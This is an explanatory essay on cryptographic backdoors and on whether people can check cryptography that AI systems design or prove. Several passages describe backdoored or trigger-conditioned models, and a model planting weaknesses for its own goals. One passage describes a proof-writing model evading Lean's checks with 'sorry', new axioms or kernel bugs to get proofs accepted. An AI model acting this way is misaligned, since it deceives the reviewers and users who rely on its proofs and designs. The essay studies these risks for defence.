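A designer who needs arbitrary numbers can take them from a source that leaves no apparent room for manipulation, such as the digits of π. Cryptographers call these *nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers*. Often the designer hashes the digits with a counter and takes the first result that passes published security tests. Anyone can repeat the procedure and get the same numbers. If NIST had made *Q* this way, the designer would have had no practical way to learn *d*.

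But somebody has to choose the rule. *How to Manipulate Curve Standards* (Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and five others, 2014) considers a designer who secretly knows of a weakness in a small fraction of elliptic curves and needs a natural-looking rule that produces one of them. She can start from π, *e* or a cosine, and she can vary the hash function, the counter format and the order of the steps. Ten such decisions with four defensible options each give more than a million rules, which she can try in private before publishing one that produces a weak curve.

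The group modelled the criteria used by real curve-makers and estimated that those behind the Brainpool curves, a set developed mainly in Germany, left a designer enough freedom to select a curve with a weakness that affects one curve in a million. Microsoft's tighter criteria left enough freedom for a weakness that affects one in a hundred thousand. To demonstrate this freedom, the group used respectable-looking rules to generate curves whose constants contain the hexadecimal digits BADA55. It did not claim that Brainpool or Microsoft had cheated.

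More generally, if a secret weakness affects one design in 2^*k* and the designer has 2^*f* defensible ways of choosing, she can expect about 2^(*f* − *k*) of them to produce a weak design. She will probably find one if *f* is at least as large as *k* and she has the computing power to search for it. With a million rules to choose from, *f* is about 20, so she can exploit a one-in-a-million weakness but not one that affects a single design in 2^100. A public rule therefore protects well against a backdoor like Dual EC's, which depends on an exact relation between two constants, but less well against a fairly common weakness that only the designer knows about.

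### Backdoors that testing cannot find

In 2017 Bannier and his colleague Eric Filiol published a cipher called BEA-1, which resembles AES and has a 120-bit key. In December they revealed that they had built a backdoor into it. According to The Register's *We need to talk about mathematical backdoors in encryption algorithms* (2017), they could recover the key in about ten seconds from 300 kilobytes of text and its encryption. They said that BEA-1 had passed all the statistical tests and analyses that NIST and the NSA officially consider, and that no one had shown how to exploit it in the ten months since publication. The lack of a published attack is weak evidence that the backdoor was hard to find, because it's unclear how many capable people had tried to break an obscure cipher. The test results are more instructive, because statistical tests detect output that doesn't look random, and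 a backdoor need not make the output look any less random.

Adam Young and Moti Yung had developed this observation into a theory in the 1990s, which they called *kleptography*, the use of cryptography against its users. An honest device makes an RSA key by multiplying two random primes. A rigged one also encrypts information about one of the primes under its maker's public key and makes the result appear among the digits of the product. Well-encrypted data look random, so the published key looks normal to everyone except the maker, who decrypts those digits and recovers the primes. Someone who takes the device apart will see that it is rigged, but will find only the maker's public key, which isn't enough to use the backdoor. The points in Dual EC work in a similar way, with *Q* as the public key and *d* as the private one.

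A reviewer can catch Young and Yung's device by reading its code. In 2020, Thomas Peyrin and Haoyang Wang tried to make backdoors that reviewers couldn't find this way, using a framework they named MALICIOUS. Its ciphers take an extra public input called a *tweak*. The designer secretly chooses two tweaks and builds the cipher so that messages encrypted under them keep a predictable difference through most of the rounds. IBM had worked to keep this weakness out of DES. The cipher hashes each tweak before using it, so even a reviewer who knows the whole design, and knows that it has a backdoor, would have to search an infeasible number of possibilities to find the two tweaks.

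Tim Beyne and Chaoyun Li replied within months. They agreed that the original pair of tweaks was hard to find, but they found other weak pairs that let them attack most of the versions Peyrin and Wang had proposed. A backdoor is supposed to be usable only by its maker, but outsiders could break these versions too. Beyne and Li thought that different parameters would repair the design, so their attack is a setback for it but doesn't rule out the approach.

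In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir extended the idea to machine-learning models. One of their constructions adds a backdoor that checks the fine detail of each input for a valid digital signature and, if it finds one, gives whatever answer the attacker wants. A tester without the private key cannot produce such an input, so the altered model passes every test that the original would pass. For some simple types of model, they hid the backdoor even from people who can inspect the finished model and its training data, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training.

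Like encryption, these proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, so somebody who could solve them might be able to detect the backdoor. In 2024 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other colleagues showed that users can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The user queries the model on random variations of the input and combines the answers, so the attacker's trigger never reaches the model intact. The method requires the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, and nobody has shown that anything similar would work for a model that designs ciphers.

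### When a machine is the designer

In most of the documented work from 2025 and 2026, AI systems attack schemes that people designed. When Anthropic described its cryptographic results in July 2026, it mentioned design only as a hope that AI would help create stronger schemes "further in the future". There is no AI-designed counterpart to AES or ML-KEM, so no public review of one can show how well people are able to check it.

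*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 191 tasks, drawn mainly from four NIST competitions. The models found a flaw in the design of SpoC, a scheme that both encrypts data and detects tampering, and used it to recover keys. They also found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a public-key scheme. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, no one had noticed either weakness before. A model that can find such flaws in other people's schemes could presumably also learn to leave one in its own.

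A laboratory may also know mathematics that the public doesn't, as IBM and the NSA did in 1974. iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption* reports that Anthropic obtained its lattice results with unreleased models and shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing. Until publication, only a few people knew of the new algorithm for structured lattices, and any of them who designed a lattice scheme then would have had an advantage over its reviewers. The advantage would have been small, because the algorithm is useless at practical sizes.

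A scheme designed by an AI system could be weak because the system made a mistake, its operator asked for a backdoor, or someone had tampered with the model. The last possibility is speculative, since Goldwasser and colleagues studied much simpler models. If such tampering proved possible, a model might design sound schemes in every trial and a weak one when its input contained a hidden trigger, so reviewers could not rely on its trial record to judge later schemes. A model that planted a weakness in pursuit of its own goals would pose the same problem.

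### Defences against a better designer

Leaving few free choices is the defence that depends least on the designer's skill, because each decision that a public rule removes makes *f* smaller, whoever is choosing. A machine could search many more combinations than a person, and so make fuller use of any remaining freedom. Reviewers can fix the rule before they see the design, or add a random number that they generate publicly after the designer has committed to everything else. Shumow and Ferguson similarly suggested generating a new random *Q* for each use of Dual EC. This defence fails if the weakness affects the whole family of schemes. A designer who secretly knew how to break all structured lattices would only have to recommend them, without rigging any constant.

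A simple structure helps too, because it gives reviewers less to search and leaves fewer places to hide a backdoor. Dual EC was simple enough for Shumow and Ferguson to explain the problem in a few slides. They also proposed discarding half of each output instead of 16 bits. An attacker would then have had to guess 128 missing bits, making the backdoor useless even to someone who held *d*. Reviewers can demand wasteful margins like this without knowing which attack they are guarding against. In public-key schemes, though, simplicity can also help attackers, who exploit regular structure, as they did with the symmetry in HAWK.

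Published justifications are the weakest of the usual defences when the designer knows more than the reviewers. Perrin and Bonnetain argue that it is much harder to hide a trapdoor when every component needs a clear justification, and that is true when designer and reviewers are equally knowledgeable. The AES table comes from a standard algebraic operation that achieves the best known values on two measures of resistance to attack, so a reader can confirm that the justification leads to the table. But Dual EC had a justification too. Its presenter told a NIST workshop in 2004 that the generator was slow because it offered "increased assurance", being based on a hard mathematical problem. A justification protects users only if it rules out the alternatives, and a language model can easily write a plausible one for almost any choice.

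Rival designers, who did much of the analysis in the AES competition, can protect users from a weakness hidden by a better designer only if at least one of them is about as good. None of IBM's public rivals knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974, so a contest would not have shown the public whether the tables in DES were safe. If one laboratory's models were far ahead of everyone else's, scrutiny by its competitors would also fail to show whether its designs were safe.

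Rivals can also help because users can combine their work. If a computer runs two random-number generators from separate seeds and combines their outputs with ⊕, an attacker who can predict one still can't predict the result. Neither generator may have access to the other's output beforehand, or a malicious one could cancel it. If banks and browsers had combined Dual EC with any sound generator in this way, knowing *d* would not have revealed their keys, and nobody would have had to understand elliptic curves to be safe. Hybrid key agreement uses the same idea. If one of the combined schemes is older than the AI systems in question, the makers of those systems had little chance to influence both. Two schemes from copies of one model would offer much less protection, since whatever corrupted one could have corrupted the other. The code that combines the schemes also has to be right, but it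 is short enough for a person to read.

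## Machine-checked proofs and verified code

Most cryptographic software is much longer than the few lines that combine two schemes, and proofs about it are longer still. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, or 130,000 pages at 50 lines a page, about libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Nobody has followed the proof, so nobody has checked it if checking requires following. But the proof assistant Lean has gone through every step, and Lean's core is short enough for a person to inspect. This is the strongest kind of counterexample to the third premise of the main argument, provided that people can tell what the proof establishes.

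### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, together with software that checks the proofs. This example concerns the simplest cipher, which combines each bit of a message with a bit of the key using the operation ⊕, written `^^^` in Lean.

```
theorem decrypts (m k : BitVec 128) : (m ^^^ k) ^^^ k = m := by
  rw [BitVec.xor_assoc, BitVec.xor_self, BitVec.xor_zero]
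```

The first line is the statement. For any 128-bit message *m* and key *k*, combining *m* with *k* twice gives back *m*, so the recipient can decrypt. The second line is the proof. It uses three facts from Lean's library to move the brackets, replace *k* ⊕ *k* with zeros, and drop the zeros.

Lean expands the second line into an argument with every step written out and passes it to the *kernel*, the part of the software that accepts a proof only if every step follows a short list of logical rules. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, is about 400 lines of code, or eight pages. Lean's is several thousand lines.

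The rest of the system can be complicated and unreliable, because a mistake there only produces a proof that the kernel rejects. The same is true of an AI model that writes proofs. A human referee may give a fluent author the benefit of the doubt, but the kernel checks every proof by the same rules. Formal proofs are long because they must include the steps an author would normally leave to the reader. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude turned a 129-page proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

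A model that can't prove a theorem might still get around the kernel. In Lean it can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, add the conclusion as a new axiom, or redefine a familiar term so that the statement becomes easy to prove. It can also use a command that runs a compiled program and accepts the result, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), which describes a proof-writing system called CryptoProver, recommends using mechanical checks wherever possible to block these workarounds, instead of instructing the model to avoid them.

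In November 2026 the Lean community had to do this for an unusually large proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean that he and Claude had written to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that reviewers used two separate tools to confirm that his statement matched the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's library of known mathematics. This ruled out that he had proved an easier statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

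Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the reviewers ran several independent checkers on a copy of the proof that could not execute any code hidden in the original files. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the day after Alpöge announced it. People's understanding of the result was well behind at that point, and a mathematician at the University of Waterloo had only begun to circulate an explanation of the methods.

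Kernels do have bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that developers had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. The worst let someone prove that 0 equals 1, and therefore any other statement. An honest author is unlikely to hit on such a bug by accident, but a model rewarded for every accepted proof might find one by trial and error. Programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

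Many tools for verifying cryptographic code have a larger trusted base than Lean. F\*, EasyCrypt and Verus, for example, send many proof steps to automatic solvers such as Z3, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and accept the results. These solvers save users a great deal of work, but nobody can inspect one the way they can inspect eight pages of HOL Light.

### Theorems that are true and worthless

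A proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof is valid, but it can't check whether the theorem states the intended property. To check that, someone has to read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses, the description of what an attacker can do and, if the theorem is about a program, the specification.

Security theorems usually describe a game. The attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and guesses which it was. If she is right with probability *p*, her *advantage* is |2*p* − 1|. Guessing by tossing a coin gives an advantage of 0, and always being right gives an advantage of 1. Now consider this theorem:

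*For every attacker, the advantage against this scheme is at most 1.*

A theorem stating that an attacker's advantage is at most 1 is true because no probability exceeds 1, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. The theorem also holds for a scheme that sends messages unencrypted. A reader who knows the definition of advantage will see the problem immediately, but one who sees only a name such as "secure" at the top of a long file may not.

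Another worthless theorem is harder to recognise:

*If no program shorter than a kilobyte prints two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, then every attacker's advantage is at most 2^-128.*

The theorem looks like an ordinary reduction to the security of SHA-256, a standard hash function, but its hypothesis is false. There are 2^257 files that are exactly 257 bits long and only 2^256 possible fingerprints, so at least two of those files have the same one. A program that contains both files and prints them would fit easily in a kilobyte. The hypothesis is that no such program exists, but one does, even though nobody knows which files it contains. Anything follows from a false hypothesis, so the theorem has a valid proof even for a scheme that sends messages unencrypted.

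The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway described this problem in 2006 and proposed stating explicitly how to turn an attacker into a program that finds two such files. A reader can then see that a successful attack would give people something they don't know how to produce. Matthew Green warns more generally on Cryptography Engineering that Lean proofs are highly sensitive to the wording of the theorem, and that checking the wording often takes a human expert.

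A reader can also test a statement by applying it to something known to be insecure. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Google DeepMind put two old bugs back into a separate copy of Signal's code, and for each one the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. If the researchers had defined security as an advantage of at most 1, no such proof would have existed. The test shows that their definitions exclude those two bugs, but the definitions might allow others.

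Choosing the right statement to prove can be harder than reasoning about it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a benchmark of 21 known bugs in four open-source projects, in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted informal proofs that the code was correct. The model found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out for itself which rules the code should obey, and all 21 when researchers supplied the rules. Part of that gap probably arose because the researchers supplied the specific rule each bug had broken, which hinted at where to look. Even so, the result suggests that people will still need to specify what code should do for some time after machines can complete the proofs without help.

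### Proofs about ML-KEM and about running code

In 2024, José Bacelar Almeida, Manuel Barbosa and colleagues used the proof assistant EasyCrypt to check the security proof of ML-KEM. Their theorem gives an exact limit on an attacker's advantage in terms of a variant of module learning with errors. They also proved that two implementations of ML-KEM compute what the specification requires, which connects the scheme's mathematics to runnable code.

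The theorem is useful, but people have to read it to notice its conditions. It treats the hash functions as a random table that everyone can consult, although the real functions are fixed programs. It also assumes that the attacker consults the table with an ordinary computer. A quantum attacker could query many entries in a single step, and covering that case needs a stronger theorem. Like every reduction, the proof does not show that the underlying problem is hard.

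Verified code was in wide use before AI systems could write its proofs. Google's Chrome browser uses elliptic-curve arithmetic generated by Fiat-Crypto, an MIT system that produces code with a proof that the code is correct. Amazon's s2n-bignum provides arithmetic on large numbers, written in the processor's own instructions, with proofs in HOL Light. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues) explains that cryptographers work at this level partly because it leaves them less to trust.

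Firefox and Linux use code from HACL\*, a library that researchers and doctoral students built over many years. According to Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, the library has 245,000 lines in the language F\*, from which a tool generates 135,000 lines of lower-level code. Another 1,800 lines of supporting code have no proof, and most of the bugs that users reported in nine years were in unproven code of this kind. The researchers twice found that the specification itself was wrong and had to change both the code and the proofs.

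Companies now apply these methods to post-quantum schemes. Apple proved that its implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA match the NIST standards, for a library that runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that this work uncovered a missing step in an early version of the ML-DSA code, which would have produced a wrong result in rare cases. Ordinary testing would probably have missed it. Microsoft is verifying new code for SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) comes with published code, specifications and proofs for ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that testing alone is inadequate because fast code full of bit manipulation rarely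 looks like the clean algorithm in the standard.

In 2026 AI systems made machine-checked proofs about code much cheaper. CryptoProver verified curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library that Signal uses, in 11.4 hours and for $466.99 in recorded model costs. That cost excludes earlier work by people, who had specified what each public function must do and written a library of facts about the arithmetic. The proofs cover only the portable version of the code, not the versions that use special processor instructions for speed.

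Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Claude started from existing tests that feed a program random input and check for crashes, and turned each into a claim about all permitted inputs. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and that Rocq checked them. They hold for programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor and in a simplified model of Linux. A library that never crashes may still calculate the wrong answer, so these proofs establish much less than those for HACL\*.

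The Signal project proved more, and took four weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million lines of proof concern the protocol and 5.3 million show that the compiled program implements it. The proofs cover the secrecy of messages and the authentication of their senders, including what happens when someone steals a key and the app later replaces it. But Libnanews' *Signal* points out that the proof relies on assumptions about the low-level cryptographic components. The CryptoProver result covers some of these components, but the two proofs use different tools and nobody has joined them.

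| Project | What the machine checked | What people still have to read or trust |
|---|---|---|
| HACL\* | 245,000 lines of F\* | Specifications, 1,800 lines of supporting code, F\* and the compilers |
| curve25519-dalek | The portable source code | Requirements for each function, a library of arithmetic facts, Verus and the compiler |
| 123 open-source libraries | 180 million lines of proof | Claims derived from tests, and a model of the processor and Linux |
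| Signal | 6.5 million lines of proof | 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, and the assumed components |
| Verified Garbage | Code for six families of processor | Specifications of each algorithm and processor |

The table's last entry, Verified Garbage (2026), leaves the most work to machines. It is an experimental library from long-time maintainers of cryptographic software. Language models wrote all its code in processor instructions, along with proofs that the code computes the right function and that its running time doesn't depend on the key. Its makers say that neither the code nor the proofs need review, so the models can optimise as aggressively as possible. Models also drafted the specifications, which people reviewed by hand.

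### Where proofs have failed

OCB2, an encryption method with a published security proof, was insecure all along. Rogaway introduced it in 2004, and it became an international standard in 2009. It encrypts a message and adds a tag so the recipient can detect forgeries. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that anyone who sees one suitable message can forge another.

OCB2 derives a secret mask *L* for each message and combines multiples of *L* with the blocks before encrypting them. The multiples satisfy 2*L* ⊕ 4*L* = 6*L*. Let *E* stand for the block cipher under the secret key, and *B* for a fixed public block that records a length of 128 bits. The attacker obtains the encryption of two blocks, *B* followed by any block *M*:

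*C*₁ = 2*L* ⊕ *E*(2*L* ⊕ *B*)

*C*₂ = *M* ⊕ *E*(4*L* ⊕ *B*)

She then sends the single block *C*₁ ⊕ *B*, arranging for the recipient to use the same *L*. OCB2 handles the final block of a message differently from the others, so the recipient decrypts this one to

(*C*₁ ⊕ *B*) ⊕ *E*(2*L* ⊕ *B*) = 2*L* ⊕ *B*

and expects the tag

*E*(6*L* ⊕ 2*L* ⊕ *B*) = *E*(4*L* ⊕ *B*).

The attacker can calculate this tag as *M* ⊕ *C*₂ without knowing the key. The recipient therefore accepts a message that nobody sent, even if the block cipher is perfect.

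The security proof for OCB2 used an earlier theorem about masked ciphers, which applies only if a scheme never uses one mask in two different ways. In this attack, 2*L* is the mask for an ordinary block when the sender encrypts and for a final block when the recipient decrypts. For fourteen years, cryptographers could follow the proof without noticing that OCB2 violated the theorem's condition. A proof assistant would not have let the author use the theorem without proving that the condition held. OCB2 is therefore evidence against the idea that following a proof is the only real check, because a machine would probably have done better here.

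The security proof for Wi-Fi was correct but covered too little. When a phone joins a network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford proved that this exchange keeps the key secret. The phone starts using the key when it receives the third message, and it numbers each packet it encrypts so that no two packets use the same stream of secret bits. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that if an attacker blocks the phone's reply, the access point sends the third message again. The phone then reinstalls the same key and restarts its numbering, so it encrypts new packets with streams it has already used.

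After that, two packets *a* and *b* may use the same secret bits *s*. If an eavesdropper combines the two encrypted packets, *s* cancels out, as the key does in differential cryptanalysis. She is left with *a* ⊕ *b*, and if she can guess part of one packet, she can read the same part of the other. This attack, called KRACK, doesn't reveal the key, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. The proof's model left out the moment when a device installs its key, so checking the proof by machine would not have helped. To catch the omission, a reader would have had to ask what a phone does with a key after agreeing on it.

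### The dispute over libcrux

In 2026 there was a public argument over how much of libcrux, Cryspen's "verified" cryptographic library, had been verified. The library includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen's claim that it offers "the highest level of assurance". Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits, published its first list of vulnerabilities on 5 February. One was in a related library, where a 32-bit counter could return to zero and make the program reuse secret bits, as in the KRACK attack.

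Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later that the guarantees cover only verified modules. He described libcrux as a young library in pre-release and said that its documentation lists what Cryspen has proved. He acknowledged two of the bugs, both in unverified code, and wrote that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes two errors in the library's formal specification of ML-KEM. The first is in decompression, which expands a short number back to the range from 0 to 3,328. Decompressing zero should give zero, but in the simplest case the specification gave 832 because its author had copied a rounding constant from the function above. The second is a missing mathematical transformation in the step that encrypts a message. The program handled both steps correctly, so it did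 not match the specification that was supposed to define correct behavior.

A proof that the program matched this specification should have failed, but it didn't, because Cryspen's build settings made the checker accept certain modules without checking them. The same settings hid a lemma stating that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit in a single bit, in a module that the documentation listed as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that any change to the code must pass verification before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software found no automated process in the public repository that ever turned on the full checks.

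Bhargavan's statement was right about the running code, because none of these three errors made libcrux compute a wrong answer. But Cryspen's users had been relying on proofs that nobody had run, and Symbolic Software was right that "verified" was the wrong word for those modules. Kobeissi, who led the criticism, later counted thirteen vulnerabilities (*Verification Theatre*, 2026). Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal, and four were in specifications and proofs. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, but Amazon documented the library's limits more systematically and ran its proofs routinely. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) raised the total to sixteen and extended the criticism to the tool that translates Cryspen's code for the checker. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach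 Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, Bhargavan conceded that "we did not do great" with the security advisories.

Anyone could have found the unchecked modules by reading the build settings. Running the specification on NIST's published test values would have exposed the rounding error, which had been in a public file for eighteen months.

### Flaws that AI systems found

Libraries without proofs depend on people or machines finding the mistakes before attackers do. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, one of the most widely used cryptographic libraries, fixed twelve vulnerabilities. The security company AISLE said its AI system had found all of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also found errors in several major libraries.

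Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 1*, describe seven bugs that their AI tool found in CIRCL, an experimental library from Cloudflare. One was in a scheme that divides an RSA key among several people. The code stored whole numbers in a format that keeps only about 16 digits, so it lost the rest. Another bug defeated the access rules in a scheme meant to let only certain users decrypt a file. Cloudflare has fixed all seven. Chaliasos and Pham's company sells the tool, but readers can confirm the bugs in the old code themselves.

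A bug of this kind is easy to check once found, like an attack that recovers a key. A clean report from an AI auditor is much weaker evidence, for the same reasons as a failed search for attacks on a cipher. A proof covers every input, however capable the attacker is, as long as its assumptions hold. This difference will matter more as models get better at finding bugs.

### A backdoor that is not in the source code

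Even perfect source code has to pass through a compiler, the program that turns it into instructions for a processor. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how to hide a backdoor in a compiler. He altered one so that whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password that he knew. He also made it recognise its own source code and add both alterations to any new copy of itself. He could then delete them from the compiler's source code. People who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong, and if they recompiled both with the altered compiler, the new copies would still contain the backdoor.

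*Reproducible builds* make part of this attack harder. Two people who compile the same source normally get slightly different files, since compilers may record details such as the date. Developers can remove these differences so that everyone gets an identical file. Users can then compare the fingerprint of a published program with those of copies that other people have built independently. This reveals tampering with a single build machine, but not with a compiler that all the builders use.

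David A. Wheeler worked out a test for that case called *diverse double-compiling*. Suppose a suspect compiler *A* comes with source code *s* and an unrelated compiler *T* is available.

1. The tester uses *T* to compile *s* and gets a new compiler, *X*. Its instructions differ from *A*'s, because *T* writes them differently, but it should do the same job.
2. She uses *X* to compile *s* again and gets *Y*.
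3. She compares *Y* with *A*. Two compilers that do the same job produce the same output, so if *A* is honest and the build is reproducible, the files match bit for bit.

If *A* contains Thompson's alterations, *Y* won't, and the comparison will show a difference. *T* can have flaws, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. The test shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

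Another answer is to prove theorems about the compiled code, as Google DeepMind did for the instructions that an Arm processor runs. If the compiler had added code that leaked Signal's keys, whether by design or by mistake, the secrecy theorem would have been false and no valid proof could exist. Compilers do contain mistakes, and Anthropic's bug tests found a previously unknown one in the compiler for Rust, the language of libcrux and much of libsignal.

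An attacker could instead use Thompson's trick on the proof checker, with a compiler that makes Lean's kernel accept one particular false theorem. Harvey Abramson raised an earlier form of this problem in 1979, when he asked who would verify the verifier. Like Wheeler's test, using several checkers written in different languages and built with different compilers makes this attack harder, because the attacker would have to corrupt all of them. The checkers still depend on the chips they run on, which can also have flaws.

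### How many pages remain

For Signal, the trusted specifications and processor description come to 26,000 lines, or about 520 pages. At 200 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, one person would need 130 hours to read them. The full proof, at 6.5 million lines, would take 32,500 hours, or about sixteen working years. People may need to read more than 520 pages, since ETV Bharat reports that the AI agents flagged one per cent of the codebase for human review. One per cent of 6.5 million lines would be 1,300 pages. Inspecting Lean's kernel as well would add perhaps another hundred pages.

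Some of this reading has to be done only once. After people have checked the description of an Arm processor, they can use it for every later program that runs on one. A single algorithm requires much less reading. NIST's standard for ML-KEM is about fifty pages, and a formal specification of it has to match only those pages. A few specialists can share the work, and a sceptic can repeat it years later.

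The third premise is therefore false for code whose purpose people can write down. They can have good reason to trust 130,000 pages they will never open, if they carefully read another 500 and run the checker themselves. The libcrux specification shows how easily people can neglect both tasks. Those 500 pages are also the best place for an AI system to hide a weakness, because the kernel would catch it in the rest. Models already draft the specifications that people then review.

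## AI systems as reviewers, and the people who check them

AI systems can review papers as well as write them. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev posted a celebrated paper that claimed to build a *SNARG*, a very short proof that a computer has carried out a long computation correctly. Its claimed security relied on the difficulty of the plain version of the mathematical problem used in ML-KEM. According to zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, Google's Gemini then reviewed the paper, criticised its own review, repeated both steps and reported a bug that human readers had missed. Guan and Yogev couldn't fix it and withdrew the main claim within days.

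They could check for themselves that the step Gemini had flagged failed, so they didn't have to trust Gemini. If Gemini had found nothing, they would have learned much less, as with a failed search for attacks. zkSecurity points out that nobody yet knows how well the method works on a large sample of papers or how many false alarms it raises.

### More reviewers, the same blind spots

Several AI reviewers together should miss fewer flaws than one would, but how many fewer depends on whether they miss the same flaws. Two reviewers are *independent* if the chance that one misses a flaw is the same whether or not the other has missed it. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of flaws, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of them.

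Now suppose that 5% of flaws are invisible to all three, perhaps because they learned from the same papers. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, so each misses 5 of the other 95 flaws in every hundred, or about 5.3% of those. If they are otherwise independent, the share that all three miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%, which is fifty times as many. Testing the reviewers one at a time wouldn't reveal this, because each gets the same score in both cases.

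| Number of reviewers | Flaws missed in 10,000, if independent | Flaws missed in 10,000, if 5% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 501 |
| 10 | Fewer than 1 | 500 |

Human experts share blind spots too. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a workshop talk, traces how HAWK's proofs became more rigorous between 2022 and 2025 while the hardness assumptions they rely on became less clean. Experts still missed the symmetry that Mythos found. An AI reviewer can therefore add a lot to a human panel if its blind spots differ from theirs.

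### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

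*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports similar results. GPT-4.1 and models from Anthropic's Claude family answered 46 hard science questions, and all four models compared got the same six wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both usually repeated it when asked again, so their apparent confidence did not reveal the error. The sample is small, and some of the overlap could be due to chance or faulty questions.

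*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among fifteen models did worse than the best single model, answering 84.3% of questions correctly compared with 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Yet at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions.

Cryptographers don't have to decide by a vote among models, which would discard a lone correct answer. If one model in fifteen reports a flaw and can demonstrate it, the other fourteen opinions don't matter. So it makes sense to collect objections from many different models and check each one, though somebody has to work through the false alarms. No way of combining the answers would have helped with the 1.6% of questions that all fifteen models got wrong.

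Multiple-choice tests are an imperfect guide to reviewing, because they offer everyone the same tempting wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models are wrong in the same way, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. This measure is easier to apply to a panel of reviewers. For two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of flaws, the figure would be about 5%, and with the shared blind spot described above, about 36%. A standards body would need this figure for flaws in cryptographic proofs and designs, and these tests don't provide it.

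A dishonest designer with access to the reviewing model can run it on many versions of a backdoored scheme and submit one that the model approves. A model that catches 90% of planted weaknesses in trials might then catch none of hers. She can't do this as easily with human reviewers, who are slow and would remember her earlier attempts.

### Questioning a stronger machine

Theorists have shown that a weak checker can sometimes test a much stronger machine by asking it questions. For example, a machine might be given two networks, each with a hundred numbered points and lines joining some of them. Its answer might be that no renumbering of the points would turn one into the other. There are about 10^158 ways to renumber the points, so nobody can try them all.

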